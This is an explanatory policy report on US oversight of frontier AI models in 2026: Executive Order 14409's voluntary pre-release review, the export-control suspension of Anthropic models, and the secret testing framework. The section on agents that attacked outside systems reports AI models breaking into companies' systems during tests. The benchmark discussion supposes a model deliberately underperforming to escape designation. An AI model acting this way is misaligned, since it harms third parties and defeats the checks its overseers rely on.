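Officials wanted to use the model as well as protect against it, even though the government was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models without restrictions. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House was now writing guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite that label.

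Officials also wanted a say in who else got Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and it happened before anyone had drafted a public rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials did not examine OpenAI's plans to widen access as closely.

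### The first reports of a White House plan

On 4 May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting AI models before release. Its sources were unnamed officials and other people who knew about the talks. The newspaper also reported, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), that a working group of technology executives and officials would examine possible review procedures, and that officials had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before.

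One option was a formal government review of each new model. Some officials preferred to give the government first access without the power to block a release, according to the Times. A White House official called talk of an order "speculation" and said any announcement would come from Trump.

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said a separate plan was under discussion. Under this plan, the Pentagon would have led safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, but not of every model companies release. One of the sources said work on the plan had begun before Mythos Preview came out, so the model can't have been the only reason officials were considering tests.

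### The agreements of 5 May

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day. According to NIST, the agreements cover testing before and after release, often with safeguards reduced, and support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Each company therefore decides whether to fix what the testers find.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations that the Commerce Department told CAISI to lead in 2025. But classified testing requires staff with the right clearances, and Kahn wrote later in May that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information.

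NIST's total of more than 40 completed evaluations may include some done after release, because NIST gave the figure just after mentioning post-release assessments. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), however, describes them as 40 pre-deployment evaluations.

Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in the programme under renegotiated memoranda, but neither NIST nor Axios reported which terms had changed.

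These agreements may not have been a response to Mythos Preview, although they came four weeks after it. NIST didn't mention the model in its announcement or say when the talks with the three companies began. The administration's AI Action Plan had recommended this kind of testing nine months before the agreements, so they might have happened anyway.

Within days, the Commerce Department took its announcement off its website. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, dates the removal to Friday 8 May and cites a Washington Post report that attributed it to "sensitivity" at the White House. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found the following Monday that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. Uren and Rozen reported no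 change to the agreements.

### Licensing, and a fight over who would test

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". "Mythos is the first," he added, in remarks quoted in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses new medicines, so Hassett was describing a licence for AI models, a much stronger measure than voluntary testing.

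Wiles wrote on X the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". She didn't mention Hassett, but Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, took the post as a sign that FDA-style approval was unlikely. Bessent spoke of a "calculus" between innovation and safety and promised that the government would "make sure that things stay safe".

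Agencies were also fighting over who would do the testing. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, The Washington Post) reported that Commerce officials and national security aides disagreed over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role. One unnamed person called it a "knife fight". According to Uren, the national cyber director had proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

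Intelligence agencies know a great deal about hacking, but CAISI already had testing staff and working relationships with developers. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should help but should not run the testing, because companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. Görgen objected on grounds of accountability, because intelligence agencies keep their evaluations secret by default and the public would learn less from them than from a civilian regulator.

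### Trump calls off the signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the following afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, without saying which. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

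The draft soon leaked, and it was milder than his remarks suggested. Gizmodo printed the text in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The order would have let developers give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 90 days before other trusted partners got them. Participation would have been voluntary, and the draft already included the clause ruling out any mandatory licence under its frontier-model provisions. Most of the rest was about defending computer systems.

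*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the cancellation. A senior White House official and two other people, all unnamed, said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March, objected at the last minute. The official and one of the others said Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that government review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The official said Sacks also feared that voluntary review might one day become mandatory. Staff had thought he supported the order, because he had reviewed it that week. Sacks did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

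His public remarks fit that account. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that he accepted the concerns about Mythos Preview as legitimate, but called pre-release approval a solution to "a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already withholding such models. He also warned on television that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. Görgen thinks he meant that the government should strengthen American systems instead of constraining American companies. The warning is a fair argument against relying only on tests of American models, but a weaker reason to reject the draft, which was mostly about strengthening American systems.

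The evidence about other callers is less clear. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk called this false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump afterwards. Semafor, also relying on unnamed sources, named both men and added that they had sympathisers in the vice president's office and the National Economic Council, which Hassett leads.

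Several chief executives also couldn't attend the signing at such short notice, and unnamed sources told both Cai and colleagues and Nextgov (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026) that this was a factor. Their absence could explain the postponement, but not why the review period was much shorter when the order came back.

Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that opponents of the draft had worked against their own aim. Without an agreed process, they said, officials would still seek access to powerful models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. The restrictions on Mythos Preview support this argument. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that a 90-day wait is a real drawback, and that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one.

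### From the draft to the signed order

Trump signed a revised order 12 days after he cancelled the first ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies largely on unnamed officials and other sources, credits Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI firms had told the administration that their models were getting more powerful and that it couldn't put off an order forever. Senior officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump gave his approval that night, and aides finished the text the next morning.

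BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two versions and found two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. The Commerce Secretary was also formally added to the consultations, where the draft had named only the director of NIST, who works under him. The NSA director's role did not change.

Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry. He wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since Trump had signed practically the same document. The change largely resolves Sacks's reported concern about speed, but not his other reported concern,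 that voluntary review will become compulsory.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the administration changed its mind about the risks of AI. The best evidence is Hassett's proposal, since a licence would have reversed the policy of the previous 15 months. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI company Humane Intelligence, told Goldman that the administration had done "a 180". But Hassett's proposal was not adopted, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts the signed order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry.

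Alarm about hacking explains the change better than a new worry about AI in general. Bessent warned the banks within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Hassett named the model, and both the draft and the signed order assess models only for their cyber capability. Officials with a broader worry would have had reason to include biological weapons or loss of human control. Anthropic's model explains the order better than it explains CAISI's agreements, which cover a wider set of national security risks and follow a plan from 2025.

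The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, and sources at leading companies told Axios that developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". Other industry figures fought the draft or tried to shorten the review. Companies clearly influenced when Trump signed and how long the government could keep a model, but both sides were responding to an effort that officials had already begun.

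The security agencies had their own reasons to want early access. The Times reported that officials were considering whether advanced models could provide capabilities useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The order gave the NSA a central role, but that does not prove that the agencies prompted the order, because one of Cai and colleagues' sources said industry officials had also asked for the intelligence community to lead the reviews.

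Electoral politics probably contributed. Unnamed sources told Mitchell that the White House was worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks before the November midterm elections. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that on 18 May Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump allies called for compulsory review of the most powerful models. Four days later, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government tests before release and 87% favoured a power to block dangerous models. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The measure Trump signed made review voluntary, which suggests that voters' worries influenced his decision to act more than they influenced the measure's terms.

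## What does Executive Order 14409 provide?

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defence of computer networks. Its rules on frontier models are all in Section 3, which takes up little more than a page in the Federal Register. Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create a classified test of hacking ability to identify the most capable models, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show those models to the government early. The order leaves nearly all the detail to these officials, and it sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part.

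### Which models count

Section 3(a) calls the test a "classified benchmarking process". Officials must use it to assess "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The order contains no sample task or threshold, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not define the term.

Three departments share the work: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks). They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary. In a June 2026 note to clients, the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as the group's leader, although the order names the Treasury first.

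The NSA's influence comes mainly from one sentence: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The only determination mentioned before it in Section 3 is the choice of threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and the order names nobody to decide whether a given model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists reads the sentence as covering both decisions, which fits the rest of the order better. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but the order gives none of them a veto.

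The Commerce Department is not on that shorter list, and the order does not mention its testing centre, CAISI.

Ropes & Gray warns that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can comment on a federal standard. Secrecy does have a practical use, since a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly enough to escape designation. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to share very little. Foreign governments could also object to developers in their countries handing models to an American intelligence agency.

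Cyber capability is the only criterion in the order for covering a model, but the framework that officials finished in August may use a different definition. The benchmark and threshold are classified, while the framework is merely unpublished, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to people briefed on the framework, it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would make the definition wider than the order's. Excluding open models makes it narrower, and the order does not require that exclusion. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw an open model once it has been released.

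The order also doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise as models improve. Ordinary models would eventually cross a fixed threshold, and officials would then spend their time on models no more dangerous than those already on sale. A threshold that moves with the best models would leave officials only a few to review, but it would exempt a model slightly behind the leaders even if that model could do serious damage. Officials can at least revise the benchmark, because the order directs them to "develop and maintain" it.

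### Thirty days before the trusted partners

Under Section 3(b), the framework must let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

The 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. Some news coverage, such as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), mistakenly described tests up to 30 days before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* corrects the mistake and adds that the order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access may last. The order also sets no date or terms for public release, so a developer and the government could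 agree to keep a model among partners indefinitely.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The order doesn't specify what officials should do with the model in that time. They might test it for dangerous abilities or use it to find and repair flaws in government software, a job that could easily take longer than a month.

The order also sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The purposes of their early access are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company would fit the second purpose, but almost any technology firm could claim to fit the first. Ropes & Gray notes that the choice of partners could affect competition, since some companies would get the most capable models before their rivals. Some organisations have another route, because Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities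 and infrastructure operators get covered models "where appropriate".

The order calls for protecting developers' secrets, but under Section 5 nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days or let its details leak, the developer could not sue based on the order alone. To sue, it would need a separate agreement with binding terms. Ropes & Gray advises developers to study those terms before opting in.

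### One model from notification to release

The table follows an invented model, Osprey, through the process in early 2027. Its developer cooperates at every stage.

| Date | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether Osprey, which is still in development, is covered | Developers can ask; officials have no deadline for answering |
| 25 January | The NSA director designates Osprey a covered frontier model | The director decides after consulting other officials |
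| 1 February | The government gets access | Access lasts up to 30 days |
| 3 March | Twelve trusted partners get access | The developer and officials choose the partners together |
| 14 April | The developer releases Osprey to the public | No provision |

The government gets Osprey 72 days before the public does, but only the first 30 come from the order. The developer chose to give its partners access six weeks before the public. It could instead have released Osprey to everyone on 4 March, or never released it beyond those partners.

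Section 3 gives officials no power to stop the release to partners on 3 March, even if they find a serious danger on 20 February. If the developer retrains the model in late March, the order doesn't entitle officials to examine the new version before its public release.

The closest real case moved faster. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government and opened it to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It planned the public launch for 9 July, 13 days later (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). The government had not yet finished the framework, and OpenAI did not say whether officials had designated the model as covered.

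### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2 requires the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with help from the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that they are real, and help decide which to patch first. Without coordination, three companies might use similar models to search the same program and send its maintainers three reports of one flaw, while nobody checks an equally important program.

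Ropes & Gray warns that someone suing a company that joins might obtain the information it had shared. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect companies that comply with its terms.

Funding is a more basic problem. The order relies on money that Congress has already approved, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. It is unclear who will pay for the cyber tools and services that the order promises to states and local authorities, or what resources agencies will have to build the benchmark. The benchmark will also need continued funding, because even hard cyber tests quickly become too easy for models, as Britain's AI Security Institute has found.

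Section 4 makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crimes.

### The national security memorandum

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) affects who tests AI for the government and how much pressure officials can put on developers, but it doesn't set up another review of models before release.

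The Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Security agencies had the same deadline to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and sharing intelligence about threats. One aim is to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

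The memorandum also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, in which Biden had made the US AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for developers. The new memorandum gives the Commerce Department no role. CAISI kept its agreements with developers, but the new presidential instructions on testing went mostly to the security agencies.

Under the memorandum's contract rules, those agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum doesn't list refusing a pre-release review as a reason to end a contract. But one of its policies is to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay", and an official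 could hold a refusal against a company under that policy.

### Can a voluntary process bind a company?

Section 3(c) bars using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this as ruling out an FDA for AI, an idea Kevin Hassett had raised in May.

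The government gives up less through this clause than it seems to. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licence through this order anyway, because no act of Congress gave him the power, and that the courts would have blocked it. The clause also limits only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to two Anthropic models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public.

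Ropes & Gray argued in June that a voluntary process can still come to bind companies, because if most developers take part, participation may become a "standard of care", the level of caution expected of a responsible company. A developer that stayed out could then face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, and might find its refusal harder to defend in a lawsuit if its model caused harm. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues add in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that such a company could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity help or trusted-partner status.

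Other critics go further and argue that the United States already has licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made it after officials had finished the framework. The two think tanks agree on this despite coming from different political camps. Their main evidence is the action against Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Both events came before the framework was ready, so they are better evidence of the administration's willingness to use its other powers than of what the order does. Even if Trump had never signed the order, the Commerce Department could still have used export controls against Anthropic. If a later president kept the order but stopped threatening to use those powers, a developer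 could refuse a review at much less risk.

The opposing interpretation is that the order is a modest measure that asks for cooperation and imposes no penalties. Levi and colleagues call it light-touch compared with the European Union's binding rules, and see it as partly a continuation of the voluntary commitments that companies made to Biden in 2023. Compulsory reporting followed those commitments within about three months, but Trump cancelled it in 2025 and went back to voluntary arrangements, so the 2023 commitments don't show that voluntary schemes must become compulsory.

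Large developers may also join because the process benefits them. Just Security notes that the order directs officials to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other outside group. The leading companies can therefore help write the rules and then help choose who gets early access. A small developer has less influence and fewer staff with security clearances, so it has less to gain from joining. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether voluntary engagement is enough or whether some models need compulsory testing before release. NYU Stern's centre thinks the order has made a compulsory system easier to build, because the government will have a benchmark to show when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

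### How it differs from Biden's order

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Cyber capability above a set threshold |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary access |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
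| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA for designation; Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security for the framework |
| Publicity | Threshold public; reports went to officials | Benchmark and threshold classified; framework unpublished |

The two orders could cover different models. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations but with little skill at hacking would have fallen under Biden's order but not under Trump's. Trump's order would cover a model that was excellent at hacking even if it were trained efficiently with 5 × 10^25 operations, too few for Biden's. Trump's trigger is closer to the danger that worries officials, but they can't apply it until somebody has tested the finished model, whereas Biden's order could require notice before training began.

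Biden's order entitled officials to reports but not to the model itself. Trump's order lets officials examine a covered model directly for up to a month if the developer agrees. If the developer doesn't agree, the order doesn't entitle officials to anything, including notice that the model exists.

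## How has the US policy worked in practice since June 2026?

By early August 2026, two months after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. They had also forced Anthropic to take two models offline and finished the voluntary review framework without releasing its text. In the autumn, Trump added a safety pact with leading companies and a new body to coordinate AI policy. Letters and court filings document some of these events, but most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people who heard about it in private meetings.

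### CAISI's public reports

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the job CAISI was already doing.

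White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. In the *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and supported the order's aim of protecting infrastructure. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and AI companies build on it.

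There is a reasonable case for holding some results back, because a report that a new model can break into a certain kind of system shows attackers what to try when they get the model. Secrecy protects much less when anyone can already download the model. Budd's main examples were of this kind: CAISI's reports on DeepSeek warned American businesses about security flaws in publicly available models, and withholding such reports leaves businesses without the warning.

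CAISI still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report. That assessment covered a Chinese model and had a British co-author, so it is weak evidence that CAISI could still publish unwelcome findings about an American model. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

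Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos models with extra safeguards, in the second week of June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and to prevent foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). He gave the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Reuters saw. The administration said it feared that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia and help them carry out cyberattacks.

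Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing the government for documents about the review framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance. The letter applied only to foreign nationals, but no company could check the nationality of all its users in that time.

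The government has not published the June letter or explained its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department its main power over goods with both civilian and military uses. Under that law, the department can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, without first making a public rule. Officials have done this fairly often to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching certain buyers in China.

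Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, and notes that neither model had been under any export restriction before. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered, for example, a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as a bank in Frankfurt.

Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways of jailbreaking the models. The company considered these weaknesses minor and said other developers' models shared them. Anthropic's account is compatible with the administration's, since a foreign intelligence service would need a way past the safeguards. But the letter covered only Anthropic's models, and if the same methods worked on rival models, officials had the same reason to restrict those too.

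Some observers suspected that officials were singling the company out because of its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Just Security reports this as speculation and suggests that the Commerce Department could end it by publishing guidance on the threat, how to remove it, and whether other models faced similar limits.

Access returned in stages. Officials first allowed an undisclosed group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Customers began using Fable 5 again on 1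 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The suspension lasted 18 days and cut off everyone's access to both models, including American customers, whom the letter did not target. One company, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. A commentator quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) thought American firms could adapt to a narrow directive, but that a broad one might push innovation offshore.

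This is the best-documented case of the administration controlling access to a frontier model. Officials acted separately from the order's pre-release review, using compulsory powers under a different law after Fable 5 was already public. They could control access only because both models were closed.

The case also supports testing safeguards earlier. If a government team had found the jailbreak in May, Anthropic might have fixed it before anyone depended on the model. But testers with a few weeks might have missed a method that the public found in days.

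Two weeks after the letter, officials got a similar result by asking OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy notes that no public order backed the request. OpenAI already knew what had happened to Anthropic, so it is difficult to judge how free the company felt to refuse.

### Agents that attacked outside systems

While officials were writing the framework, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own tests had caused real break-ins. After OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic said that some of its models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to the last week of July, days before the White House confirmed that the framework was ready. By 10 September, Anthropic had revealed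 another incident, the fourth of its kind according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

These incidents increased the pressure on the White House to act, but early access to a model can't prevent accidents during testing, as Britain's institute found in its own tests that summer. How officials hold and test a model therefore matters as much as how long they have it.

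OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House that week. A company spokesperson told Rozen that Altman discussed the details of the voluntary tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. It is not publicly known whether the break-ins changed the framework.

### A finished framework that nobody may read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the framework was completed on 1 August, the deadline in the order.

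On 4 August officials presented the framework to a small group of companies that included Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that three sources said the White House would not publish the framework. An unnamed White House official defended the decision, saying that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

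The table sets out what is known about the framework and where the information comes from.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is it finished? | Yes, by 3 August | A White House official |
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Unnamed people briefed on it |
| What counts as "state-of-the-art"? | The framework has no clear definition | Unnamed people briefed on it |
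| Where does the model stay during review? | In a high-security environment that logs all access | Press reports cited in the lawsuit |
| Can the developer's staff use it then? | Their access is restricted | Press reports cited in the lawsuit |
| Who carries out the review? | Officials from several parts of the administration | Press reports cited in the lawsuit |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Unknown | The White House has not disclosed them |
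| What legal authority does it rest on? | Unknown | The White House has not disclosed it |

The restriction on staff would go well beyond the order, which gives the government early access but doesn't take the model away from its developer. It is unclear from reports whether most employees would lose access or only some. If most would, taking part would disrupt a developer's work more than the 30-day limit suggests, because the developer could not use its best model to write code or plan its next training run during the review. That would weaken David Sacks's argument that companies can take part without delay. On the other hand, the rule would limit internal deployment for a month, and a locked and logged model would be harder for a thief or a misbehaving agent to exploit.

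Rozen says the completed tests measured hacking ability, so it is unclear whether reviewers also look for the other national security risks that the reported definition could include.

The framework does not cover open-weight models for now. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Adding them would close one of the framework's largest gaps, at least for American developers willing to take part.

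Both industry and campaigners have objected to the secrecy. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry in the industry that firms that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework to be published, arguing that Congress needed to see the administration's rules while writing its own.

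Officials could have good reasons to keep parts of the framework private. Publishing the location of a secure facility or the procedures for guarding a model would help a thief. The worry that developers might game the threshold is a less convincing reason, because the White House has briefed the leading developers, which have the most to gain from avoiding it, but left out smaller companies, Congress and independent researchers.

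### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sent the same request to four offices: the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had ordered the Anthropic suspension. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the review. The request also covered the new cybersecurity clearinghouse.

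The National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over whatever the law required by the end of the month.

The group has a strong argument about classification, because the order allows officials to classify the benchmark that identifies covered models but contains no such provision for the framework. Officials have also shown the framework to private companies and acknowledged that it is unclassified. The group's case is stronger because the framework is finished, and agencies can usually withhold drafts and internal advice more easily than a policy they have adopted.

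Some of Protect Democracy's other claims go further than the evidence. The group says the executive branch chooses which companies can release their products. That fairly describes the Anthropic suspension, but the order's voluntary review gives officials no power to refuse a release. The group also objects that the framework has no legal authority. A government doesn't need a special law to ask a company for help, although such a request puts more pressure on the company after the June suspension.

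By 15 September the White House science office had released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that openness could prevent.

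The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but it did not make the framework public. By early November, the National Cyber Director's office had written to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Which models have gone through the review?

In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy told the court on 1 September that new frontier models were "moving through the secret review process now". The claim is plausible, since the leading companies had agreed to the arrangement four weeks earlier and several were preparing new models. But Protect Democracy had not seen the framework and, as the plaintiff, was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly.

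OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate. Altman discussed upcoming models at the White House in late July, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the August meeting. That was enough time for a full review, but the dates don't show that one took place.

Two other OpenAI models provide less evidence of how the policy works. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before officials had finished the framework, and it attributed its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra to its own standards.

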